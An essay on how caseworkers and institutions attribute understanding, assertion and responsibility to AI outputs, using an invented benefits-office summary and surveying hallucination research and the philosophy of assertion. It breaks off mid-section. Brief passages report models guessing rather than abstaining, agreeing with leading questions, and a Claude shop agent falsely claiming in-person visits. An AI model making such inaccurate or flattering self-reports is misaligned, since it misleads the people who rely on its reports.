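# How people attribute understanding, belief and responsibility to AI outputs in institutional decisions

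## What do people attribute to an AI output, and what is at stake for an institution?

An AI output is any text, score, flag or recommendation that an artificial intelligence system produces and a person or organisation may act on. Hospitals, courts, police forces, banks and public offices now act on such outputs in their ordinary work. How they use an output depends a good deal on what the people who work there take it to be, and those people often decide this without noticing. Psychologists study this habit, philosophers dispute whether it is sound, and courts and regulators have to decide who is responsible when an output turns out to be false.

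### A sentence in a benefits file

In an invented case, a benefits office uses an assistant built on a large language model, a system that developers train to continue text and then tune to answer users. A caseworker opens the file of a woman whose payments are up for review. The file holds about sixty pages of forms, bank statements and notes of telephone calls, which the assistant has condensed to one page. One line of the summary reads, "The claimant did not report income in March."

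The line is ambiguous. It is true if she earned nothing in March and so had nothing to report, but also if she earned something and didn't report it. It is false if she phoned the office about her earnings and a clerk recorded the call under the wrong heading.

The caseworker may take the line as a claim that someone is answerable for. Offices depend on such claims. When a colleague writes that a form never arrived, others rely on the note because they can ask her about it, and because she will have to explain herself if she was wrong. A caseworker who takes the line this way can put it straight into a letter to the claimant. If the claimant objects, the caseworker has to look for the person who made the claim. Neither the supplier nor the manager who bought the software read the file. Possibly nobody has made the claim unless the caseworker adopts it herself.

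She may instead assume that the assistant understood the file. She then believes that it read and weighed all sixty pages and would have mentioned a telephone call if there had been one, so she treats the lack of any mention as evidence that there was no call. She may also read "did not report" as "concealed", since a reader who understood the case would hardly mention that nothing happened. The office stops the payment. If the claimant protests, the caseworker may ask the assistant again and count the new answer as a second opinion.

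Or she may treat the line as text that still needs checking, and use it only as a reason to look at March. She opens the bank statement and the call log and notes which document supports the decision. The office gets a better-supported decision but spends more time on it, perhaps all the time the assistant had saved.

*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on AI transcription tools in social work across 17 local authorities. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking the generated records, while others spent hours. They had caught errors ranging from garbled names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. The sample was small, and interviews cannot show how many errors went unnoticed.

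### Mental, communicative and moral attributions

In everyday talk about AI, people mix three kinds of attribution. They make mental attributions when they say that an assistant understands a file or believes that someone hid her earnings. They make communicative attributions when they say that it asserted something, told them something or corrected them. An assertion here is a speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. People make moral or legal attributions when, for example, they say that the assistant is to blame for a stopped payment.

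Among people, understanding a claim, asserting it and being responsible for it are easily separated. A press officer can assert a toxicology finding that she does not understand, a trainee can understand a whole file without asserting anything, and a caseworker can deserve blame for a line that she neither wrote nor quite believed. So a good argument that a system understands would not show that it asserts anything, still less that it can bear blame. In conversation, though, people move quickly from "it understood the case" to "it told us" to "it got that wrong". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that phrases such as "the AI decided" can hide the human decisions about design, procurement and configuration behind an output. They also suggest that grammar contributes to this shift, because a verb like "says" encourages readers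 to treat its subject as an intentional speaker.

Psychologists call the mental part of these attributions *mind perception*, meaning how much mind people see in an entity, regardless of how much it has. They usually divide it into agency and experience, following *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In that study, visitors to a website compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, and their ratings fell along these two dimensions. *Agency* covers self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought, while *experience* covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Respondents saw much agency and little experience in God, for instance. Perceived agency correlated strongly with how far they thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death (0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while perceived experience correlated strongly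 with their reluctance to harm a character (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

The study used only thirteen characters, none of which was a system that writes, and other psychologists have since argued for a three-part division into body, heart and mind. The distinction between thinking and feeling is still useful for the benefits office, because a fluent summary suggests memory, communication and thought. A caseworker can credit the assistant with those abilities, and so find it natural to blame the assistant, without supposing that it feels anything.

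### How a language model produces a sentence

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining* they fit it to a large body of text until it assigns sensible probabilities to possible continuations. After "The claimant did not report", for example, it should give "income" a much higher probability than "giraffes". To generate text, software picks a next word or piece of a word according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. In *post-training* developers adjust the model further, often using human ratings, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The office's assistant includes the claimant's file in the text that the model continues. Some products add a checking step, but the basic process does not compare the finished sentence with what happened in March.

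A *hallucination* is false content that a language model produces in the same fluent form as true content. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every training text were true. Their argument compares generating text with an easier task, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Now test the model as a sorter on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Its rate of false output when generating then has a floor:

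error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. The middle term is also small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In their birthday example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and no pattern in the data separates them. A model that never learned the date is therefore bad at sorting true dates from false ones, and so bad at generating true ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model writes wrong dates in the same grammar as right ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by looking.

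The evidence for the line about March, unlike that for a birthday, is in the file rather than the training text. Researchers therefore distinguish errors by how they relate to the source. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), writing about medical notes, calls an error *intrinsic* if the summary contradicts its source and *extrinsic* if it adds something missing from the source. If the call log records that the claimant rang about her March earnings, the assistant's line contradicts the file. If the March pages are missing, the line adds a finding that the file cannot support. That error is harder to catch because the caseworker will find no page that conflicts with it.

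Post-training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", and developers tune their models to do well on tests. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which also encourages guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. This is a concern for an office whose staff ask leading questions, because the model may simply agree with them.

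How far all this can improve is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, as well as evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof does not rule out a system that never states a falsehood, because one that answered "I don't know" to everything would fail to match the truth without saying anything false. Improvement in practice therefore depends on whether developers get systems to abstain at the right moments. A designer could also use the uncertainty signals to mark doubtful lines in a summary, but a caseworker will see those marks only if somebody has built them in.

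Newer models still have this problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the software packages that five recent models named did not exist. Naming packages is a narrow task, so this is weak evidence about benefits files. In a setting closer to public offices, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

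The word "hallucination" itself attributes a mental state to an AI system, and some scholars want to replace it. Freire and colleagues report critics' objection that a person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience, while a model can generate a false sentence without anything comparable happening. Proposed replacements include "confabulation", "mirage" and "bullshit" (talk produced without concern for truth), but none has displaced the original term.

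### Chatbots, risk scores and alarms

Institutions relied on automated outputs long before chatbots. A bank's credit score or a hospital monitor's alarm addresses one question, set in advance, in a fixed format, and its makers can measure how often it is wrong. People can follow such outputs too readily, which researchers call automation bias, but few would talk about an alarm as if it made claims or changed its mind.

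A chatbot produces sentences on almost any subject. Because it has no single task, it has no single error rate, and a manager who knows that it summarises bank statements well has learned little about how it handles telephone notes. Its outputs also have the form in which people ordinarily express beliefs. They are often in the first person, and they include answers to follow-up questions and apologies. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression of a mind behind the words *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They allow that people may still have this impression when they know they are dealing with a computer.

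### What is different inside an institution

A private user who asks a chatbot about a tax form bears most of the consequences of believing its answer. In the benefits office, if a staff member believes a wrong answer, the claimant loses the money. She did not choose the assistant, may not know it exists, and cannot take her case to a rival office.

Work in an office also passes from one person to another. The caseworker reads the summary, a second officer approves the decision, a clerk stops the payment, and six months later an appeals officer opens the file. Each can assume that someone earlier did the checking. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls this the problem of many hands: outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, and officials have often moved on before their decisions take effect. The line about March may never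 have had an author, and by the time of the appeal it looks like the rest of the file. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, which relays the Ada Lovelace findings, includes the warning that such tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences.

The duty to give reasons is also at stake. A public office that stops a payment generally has to be able to say why, for example by pointing to a bank statement or a form that never came. "The assistant wrote it" tells the claimant where a sentence came from, but doesn't give a reason for the decision.

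An institution can treat an output as authoritative even when nobody in it thinks the output deserves this. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, separate trust (what people expect of a system) from reliance (whether they use its outputs) and authority (what the rules require them to do with those outputs). Suppose the office's software copies the assistant's line into the decision form, and staff must justify any change in writing. A caseworker with forty files waiting may let the line stand even if she thinks the assistant is unreliable. She would express scepticism if asked, but the claimant would still lose her payment.

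When the decision proves wrong, people often use *responsibility*, *accountability* and *liability* interchangeably. *Responsibility* here means eligibility for praise or blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from responsibility as a capacity, as a virtue ("a very responsible child") and as a role. *Accountability* is an actor's duty to explain and justify what it did to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. In Bovens's analysis of this relation, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Liability* is the legal obligation to bear the consequences of a harm, for example by paying damages.

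Suppose the claimant did phone about her earnings, and the office wrongly stopped her payments. The office may have to repay her even if no employee did anything blameworthy, which is liability without moral responsibility. The caseworker may have to explain her decision to a tribunal, which may find that she did nothing wrong. A manager who knew that the summaries left out telephone notes and said nothing deserves blame even if no forum ever calls him. Philosophers disagree about whether AI also creates responsibility gaps, harms for which someone should answer but no one meets the usual conditions for blame. A forum can still hold the organisation as a whole accountable without first identifying the official at fault. The assistant cannot easily be the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability. It can generate an explanation and respond to questions, but the definition also requires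 that the actor may face consequences, and it is not obvious how a reprimand or a fine would affect software.

### Describing attributions and justifying them

Experiments, interviews and case files can show what people attribute to AI outputs. Judging whether they are right takes different evidence, about how the system works, what understanding or assertion requires, and which moral or legal principles govern blame. If nine in ten caseworkers said that the assistant understood the file, that would be evidence about how caseworkers see the assistant, but it would not establish that the assistant understood the file. Proof that it understood nothing would not by itself stop any of them from relying on it.

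The vocabulary can blur the difference between describing an attribution and calling it mistaken. Freire and colleagues define *anthropomorphism* as attributing human-like properties to something non-human, whether or not the attribution is warranted, so calling a caseworker's attitude anthropomorphic does not imply that she is wrong. The term *ELIZA effect*, named after an early chatbot, does imply a mistake, because it means reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

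The answer may also differ between kinds of attribution. It could be right to treat the line about March as the office's own statement once the office has put it in a letter, regardless of what happened inside the assistant. A later assistant might understand benefits files better than the people who process them, without anyone taking responsibility for what it writes.

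## Can an AI output be an assertion?

A caseworker who copies "The claimant did not report income in March" from an AI output into a letter treats the sentence as a claim that somebody has made. Philosophers of language have long debated what it takes to make a claim, and since at least 2013 some have asked whether a machine can make one. The answer affects whom the caseworker can turn to when the sentence looks wrong.

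### What an assertion requires

Producing a sentence, even a true one, is not enough to assert it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone makes no claim about Chad, because she is not presenting the sentence as true.

Many philosophers add that an asserter is subject to a norm. On Timothy Williamson's version, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, one must "assert that p only if one knows that p". The evidence comes from how people challenge each other. If a clerk writes in the file that the claimant never phoned, a colleague may ask "How do you know?", and the clerk cannot deflect the question by replying that she never said she knew. If she switches to "I think she didn't phone", people take her to be making a weaker claim. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) reject so strict a norm, arguing that assertion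 demands no more than belief does, and that fairly modest confidence can be enough for belief.

On either view, a speaker can break the norm and still make an assertion. A clerk who says there was no call, but is only guessing, has made an assertion, though an improper one. So language models' hallucinations don't show that their outputs aren't assertions, since people assert falsehoods too.

According to an influential view that Marsili examines in *The definition of assertion*, asserting something also commits the speaker to its truth. Other people may then expect her to give reasons, to avoid contradicting herself, and to withdraw the claim if it turns out to be unsupported. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that she owes this to particular people. If a clerk tells a claimant that the office is open on Saturday and it is shut, the claimant has a complaint that a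 passer-by does not.

### The Thesis of Chatbot Assertion

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) define the *Thesis of Chatbot Assertion* as the claim that chatbots built on large language models can make assertions, and that some of their current outputs are assertions. They take the thesis seriously but do not ultimately accept it.

The case that chatbots can make assertions rests partly on what their outputs are for. Developers tune chatbots to give informative answers, and people keep using them because the answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also appear to do different things with words, such as asking, warning, quoting and playing. A complaint about hallucination makes sense only when a chatbot seems to present something as fact, not when it invents a dragon for a bedtime story. Finally, chatbots behave much like people who make assertions. They usually offer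 reasons when a user challenges an answer and often retract it when she shows that it was wrong, which a thermometer or a recorded message cannot do.

The benefits assistant fits this description. The office bought it to summarise files accurately, and if the caseworker asks what the line about March is based on, it will probably cite a page.

Williams and Bayne also consider the objections serious. One is that asserting requires understanding, and a system trained only on text may not understand its own sentences. Another is that asserting requires certain attitudes. A speaker may be lying, but she must be capable of believing or disbelieving what she says, and she must intend to say it. Ants that happen to trace a true sentence in the sand have not said anything. Classical theories also require a speaker to reason about her hearer's mind. A further objection is that nobody can assert unless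 the norms of assertion apply to her, just as nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are in force, and it is unclear what would make those norms apply to software.

Williams and Bayne's solution is to treat the capacity to assert as a matter of degree. A toddler asked what she did today may answer "zoo!". She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo, but she only partly understands the words, other minds and the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, and they think chatbots do something broadly similar, with a different mix of strengths. They think most of the objections show only that chatbots have the relevant capacities in part. They cite experiments in which researchers found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true, and could make the models treat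 false statements as true by shifting those patterns. These experiments don't settle whether the models have beliefs, and Williams and Bayne admit that their verdict on current chatbots depends on evidence that may change.

Some philosophers would rather change the theory of assertion. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), suspect that existing theories are too closely modelled on human beings, and expect that a more abstract notion of assertion would cover AI systems. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop this notion and show that it is better than existing ones.

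Williams and Bayne report that Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject degrees of assertion, holding that asserting, like promising or betting, is something one either does or doesn't do. This seems too strict for toddlers, but it has some force in an office. The claimant needs somebody who will justify the line about March, and a proto-asserter, which meets only some of the conditions for asserting, doesn't obviously meet that need even in part. Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models are responsive to norms, because they adjust and repair what they produce when corrected, but that they don't own norms in the sense of treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. The assistant can therefore do much of what a good informant does in a conversation without anyone being answerable for its summary.

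### Can anyone sanction a language model?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. An entity must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, since its outputs serve only to continue text in a likely way. Tuning a model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means keeping to what its sources support, may give its outputs the function of describing things accurately. They argue that such a model still fails the second requirement.

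The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is chiefly a loss of credibility. According to Williams and Bayne, the argument requires that hearers track a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. The benefits office can easily record the assistant's mistakes. The assistant may also count as sensitive to such assessments, because human ratings shape a model's behaviour during post-training. But Butlin and Viebahn think such systems have no interests of their own, so they see no sense in which a poor rating is bad for the assistant.

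They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a feedback button. After enough people press the button to report a wrong reading, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy, and it responds to their reports, yet it seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts that the temperature is 19 degrees or that pressing the button punishes it.

One explanation of why a possible loss matters to assertion comes from biology, where a signal that burdens its sender can be credible because it would burden dishonest senders more. *Assertions deterrent or handicap* describes Green's application of this idea to speech. On this account, an asserter stands to lose credibility if she breaks the norms of assertion, and this liability gives hearers some reason to rely on her.

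On this explanation, a sanction seems to require a speaker with something at stake, but the speaker doesn't have to feel the harm. A peacock's tail is a burden whether or not the bird minds it. Organisations are a closer comparison. A bank has no feelings, but it can lose customers and its licence if it publishes false accounts, and it changes what it publishes to keep them. Butlin and Viebahn's condition also leaves some room for a speaker that isn't conscious, because they suggest that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

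Retraining is doubtful as a sanction. It can make later outputs more accurate, which is much of what people want from sanctions, but recalibrating the thermometer does the same for its readings. Butlin and Viebahn also require that the agents who interact with the speaker can sanction it, and the caseworker cannot retrain the assistant. At most she can report a bad summary, and the supplier may or may not use her report when it trains the next version. The assistant may apologise to her, but an apology doesn't mean it has anything at stake.

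Withdrawing the model looks more like a punishment, because it resembles dismissing an employee. The party punished is the supplier, which loses a contract and so has a reason to do better. The assistant itself would lose something only if it had a stake in remaining in use. That seems unlikely for LaMDA and Sparrow, the early Google and DeepMind chatbots that Butlin and Viebahn discuss. A system that pursued goals over months and protected its reputation to achieve them would be a harder case.

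Williams and Bayne accept the mixed result and treat it as further evidence for proto-assertion. They point out that losing credibility isn't clearly bad for small children either. They also say that the thermometer is not a proto-asserter because it lacks so much else, including the ability to explain a reading and anything like beliefs. If toddlers do assert, the sanction requirement is too strict as a general theory of assertion. It is more plausible for official statements, where the people affected rely on being able to hold someone accountable for an error.

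### Other minds and respect between speakers

Two recent arguments deny more directly that language models assert anything. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) draws on the views of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. But explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires is a kind of causal reasoning, as when a caseworker supposes that a claimant didn't ring because she thought the office was shut. Tiehen concludes that the models lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

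To get from there to assertion, Tiehen needs a premise that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. On Grice's analysis, a speaker who tells someone something has three intentions:

1. that the hearer come to believe it;
2. that the hearer recognise this first intention;
3. that the hearer believe it partly because of that recognition.

Tiehen argues that an entity with no grasp of other minds cannot have such intentions and therefore cannot perform speech acts. He acknowledges that language models do fairly well on theory of mind tests, but replies that they use a different mechanism from humans and fail to show a form of behaviour that a system with the real ability should show.

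The argument needs all of these premises, and the first is partly about what particular systems can learn. The Gricean premise can be doubted for other reasons. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without nested intentions, and that an official's "I hereby sentence you" gets its meaning largely from the role and the institution. Standard letters are like the official's words. A benefits office may send thousands of them without anyone forming an intention about a particular reader's beliefs, and each recipient can still say that the office told her something. So the letter may be an assertion even if Tiehen is right about the assistant.

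Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies on moral grounds that an AI output can be an assertion. He uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for the kind of speech by which people, in the best cases, pass on knowledge by giving their word. In those cases the speaker takes proper account of what the hearer is trying to find out and acts accordingly, a disposition Almotahari calls *discursive respect*. He then argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect has a duty to return it. Someone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it isn't doing her share.

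Suppose a caseworker closes the window while the assistant is halfway through an answer. She owes it no explanation or apology, whereas walking away from a colleague mid-sentence would be rude. If the assistant had discursive respect for her, she would owe it some in return. Since she owes it no such respect, it has none for her, and without the capacity for such respect it cannot assert. Almotahari suggests that what it lacks may be a kind of vulnerability. Disrespect can make a person feel small, and nothing comparable can happen to a present-day language model.

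The argument depends on the judgement that nobody owes a chatbot anything, which someone who already considered chatbots real conversational partners would not accept. Almotahari expects some resistance because people report feeling pressure to be polite to chatbots. He compares them to players who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't a dog. His technical sense of "assertion" also excludes much that people ordinarily call assertion, including what very young children say. A benefits letter is also very different from the cases that best fit his argument, because the claimant didn't start the conversation and can't easily steer it.

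### Proxies, props and simulations

If the assistant asserts nothing, someone else may still be asserting something through it. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013 with the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the father is responsible for the request. Similarly, a person or organisation makes a *proxy assertion* through words that something else produced. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so the statements are the department's own.

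Williams and Bayne raise two objections to the proxy model. First, an ordinary chat has no obvious *principal*, the party for whom the proxy speaks, because no human being chose or saw the sentence. Second, where there is a principal, they adapt a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot is like someone who reads out another person's script, it is only a conduit, but this description ignores how much more it does than a talking clock. If it is like a spokesman who is free to choose his words, it makes assertions itself, about what its principal believes, and this raises again all the doubts about its understanding and interests. Löhr accepts the proxy model for orders placed with a shop through a voice assistant, but argues that in real conversation it leaves a "speech act responsibility gap".

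These objections count against proxy assertion as a general theory of chatbots, but they matter less inside an institution, because we can hold the benefits office to its statements without explaining why the assistant seems cleverer than a clock. The problem there is that a script normally contains what the principal has already decided to say, whereas the office approves the assistant's sentence only after it is written, if at all. An office can approve in advance by declaring that every summary forms part of the official record, but it then commits itself to sentences it hasn't read. That is reckless, and improper by Williamson's norm, but people can make assertions without knowing them to be true, and presumably offices can too. If there is no such policy and the summary is only a working aid for staff, the office has not yet asserted that the claimant failed to report income.

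Other philosophers hold that users play make-believe with the chatbot as a prop, treating it as a speaker the way children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. This *fictionalism* explains why talking to a chatbot feels like conversation without supposing that the chatbot can converse. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, chatbots are the same kind of thing as calculators and merely make better props. A more practical difficulty is that a caseworker in the benefits office who stops a payment because of the summary is really relying on it, whereas a child doesn't expect the box to put out a real fire.

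Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, builds on the make-believe view. He calls chatbot outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions, but no one takes on the commitments that an assertion involves. He compares them to the failed speech acts that J. L. Austin studied, which lack some condition for success. Sambrotta rejects proxy assertion because typical chats have no principal. He also rejects proto-assertion. A toddler has an incomplete grasp of the norms of reasoning, but on his view a language model responds to a different kind of norm, about which words tend to occur together, and further training only refines this. Williams and Bayne would dispute that, given the evidence that models have some internal representation of truth. Still, Sambrotta's label fits the line about March quite well while it remains unread in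 the summary, because it looks just like a colleague's note but nobody vouches for it.

### Before and after the caseworker signs

Before the caseworker signs anything, the assistant has asserted the line only if the full Thesis of Chatbot Assertion is true. On Williams and Bayne's view, it has proto-asserted the line. Butlin and Viebahn, Tiehen, Almotahari and Sambrotta all imply that it has asserted nothing. A defender of proxy assertion can say that the office asserted the line, but only if the office endorsed the assistant's summaries in advance.

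Once she signs a letter containing the line, the disagreement largely disappears. She can understand the sentence, she has a reputation to lose, and the claimant can ask her how she knows. Because she has authority to write on the office's behalf, the office has made the claim too. If she didn't check the file, her assertion is faulty because she lacks adequate grounds for it, but it is still an assertion. Courts may reach a different conclusion about whose statement it was, since they apply legal rules.

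The caseworker's signature also affects what the line means. The line could mean that the claimant had no earnings or that the claimant had unreported earnings, and while it was only in the summary, nobody had chosen between the two. After the letter arrives, the claimant can ask which one the office meant, and the caseworker has to choose one and defend it.

When a caseworker signs a decision with an AI-generated summary attached, it may be unclear whether they are adopting only the conclusion or every sentence on the page. An office can settle this by having staff mark which statements they have checked and adopted. Signing also doesn't turn the summary into a second person's claim. An appeals officer who finds the same sentence in the summary and the decision letter might think that two sources agree, when the caseworker copied the sentence from the summary.

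### Testimony and instrument readings

People can learn things from a source that asserts nothing, such as the temperature from a thermometer. Almotahari adopts the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between *informants*, who tell people things, and *indicators*, which people learn things from by observing them. The same person can be both. For example, a claimant may tell the caseworker that she is well while her cough indicates that she isn't.

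Trusting a speaker and trusting an instrument call for different kinds of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* summarises Elizabeth Fricker's view that a "telling" is an assertion that aims to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows. The hearer relies on the speaker's word. Philosophers dispute whether the hearer also needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, or may believe by default unless something seems wrong. An instrument cannot vouch for its readings, so trust in it has to rest on its record: how often it is right, in what conditions, and when someone last checked it.

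Different discoveries undermine trust in a colleague's word and trust in an instrument's reading. If a caseworker learns that a colleague didn't care whether her note was true, the caseworker loses her reason to take the colleague's word. A thermometer can't care whether its reading is true, but that is no reason to doubt the reading. If the colleague turns out to be wrong, the caseworker can complain to her, but she would take a complaint about a thermometer to whoever maintains it.

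What a source leaves out can also be evidence. If a colleague who has read the file and wants to help doesn't mention a telephone call, that is some evidence that there was none. An instrument's silence is evidence only about what the instrument reliably detects, so a silent smoke alarm doesn't show whether there is a gas leak. A caseworker who infers from an AI assistant's summary that the claimant never rang is treating the assistant as an informant rather than an instrument.

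Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller doubt that the distinction matters so much. They ask why an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion if the same announcement by a computer is not. The computer's announcement has the same function, sounds the same, and gives passengers knowledge in the same way. Almotahari replies that the way is different, because only the employee's announcement transmits knowledge through cooperation. Passengers may have little reason to care about this difference, since in both cases they take the airport to be telling them the gate and would complain to the airport if it were wrong. The example therefore supports proxy assertion at least as well as it supports assertion by machines.

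An AI output can be useful even if it isn't an assertion. Almotahari allows that a sufficiently reliable model could transmit knowledge, perhaps as monkeys' calls do. But a caseworker who wants to treat the line about March like an instrument reading needs to know how often the assistant leaves out telephone calls when it summarizes files like this one. The office could find out by comparing a sample of summaries with the full files. If nobody has done so, she should check the call log.

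## When is it right to say that an AI system understands or believes something?

A caseworker who says that an AI assistant "understood the file" may be speaking figuratively, or she may mean it literally and expect the assistant to notice whatever a careful colleague would. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, asks whether the system has the mental state that such a remark attributes to it, and whether it is appropriate to talk as if it did. He concentrates on the states that people use to explain everyday behaviour, chiefly belief, desire and intention, and leaves consciousness aside.

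### "It only predicts the next word"

Shevlin argues that a description of how language models work isn't enough to show that they have no minds. Many critics think it is. They say that if the software only does arithmetic to find a likely next word, talk of belief adds nothing, a position Shevlin calls the "mindless machines" view. He draws on the cognitive scientist David Marr, who pointed out that we can describe the same information-processing system by its purpose, by the procedure it follows, or by the physical parts that carry out the procedure. These descriptions are compatible, so a complete account of a caseworker's neurons wouldn't show that she has no beliefs about the file.

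In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that a system trained to predict words can do nothing but predict words. This inference ignores post-training and confuses the goal that shaped a system with what the system ended up doing. The book describes a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip one piece, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Learning to predict moves had apparently given the model something like a map of the board, although later work suggests that it relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb.

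How a system works inside still matters for some mental concepts. About 4 per cent of people report having no mental imagery, yet they do well at tasks such as rotating an object in the mind, which most people do by picturing it. We say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery *deep*, because they apply only if the right sort of process produces the behaviour. Nausea and pain are also deep. *Shallow* concepts depend mainly on what a system does, and Shevlin thinks belief and desire are fairly shallow, because we attribute them based on stable patterns of behaviour. If a colleague buys a lottery ticket every week, we conclude that she wants to win without asking about her brain. So a chatbot's unfamiliar construction is a strong reason to doubt that it feels sick, but a weaker reason to doubt that it believes Paris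 is in France.

Some philosophers deny that belief is shallow. Jerry Fodor held that a belief involves an internal representation with a sentence-like structure, which a system could lack while behaving exactly like a believer. Others hold that beliefs strengthen with repetition and that contrary evidence makes the believer uncomfortable, which seems unlikely to be true of a language model. Shevlin replies that whether belief requires such features depends on what we want to explain. In the same way, a biologist studying vertebrate eyes will insist on one type of light-sensitive cell, while one studying vision in all animals has to allow for the different type found in insects. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also argues that everyday practice gives us a provisional reason to attribute undemanding states such as knowledge and belief to language models, but that consciousness calls for more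 caution.

Understanding could be deep or shallow. Some people use the word for an inner experience of insight, which would make it deep. But when a supervisor says that a trainee understands the rules on income, she mostly means that he will apply them correctly to cases he hasn't seen before. This shallow sense is the one that matters to the claimant.

### Playing the part of a careful assistant

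Another option is to treat a chatbot as playing a role. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend this so that people can talk about a chatbot's beliefs and goals without meaning it literally, much as an audience talks about the characters in a play. Shevlin examines a stronger version, "mere roleplay", which adds that the model has no mental states.

Role-play is a good explanation for the false things that models write about themselves. The AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices. The model wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Both claims fit the role of a shopkeeper. Similarly, "I have carefully reviewed all sixty pages" fits the role of a conscientious assistant, so a caseworker who reads it learns very little about whether the model's summary reflects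 all sixty pages.

Shevlin's main objection is that a role normally has an actor behind it. An actor plays an angry man convincingly because she intends to look angry and knows how angry people behave. If nothing behind the chatbot has beliefs or intentions, it is hard to see why supposing that it has them helps us predict its behaviour. Perhaps the model stitches together patterns from human writing, much as the Surrealists made drawings by taking turns, each seeing only a fragment of what the others had drawn. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but finds it less convincing for current assistants, which keep a steady persona while they search the web and take in new information.

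A related dispute is whether the character itself could have a mind. Jonathan Birch argues that it could not, because several models may process one conversation, so no single continuous thing corresponds to the character. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against dismissing characters as projections in the user's mind.

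### The intentional stance and quasi-beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen, without knowing anything about its program. Dennett held, roughly, that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour we can usefully explain this way. He denied that this makes belief a fiction, because the stance works only where the behaviour has real patterns.

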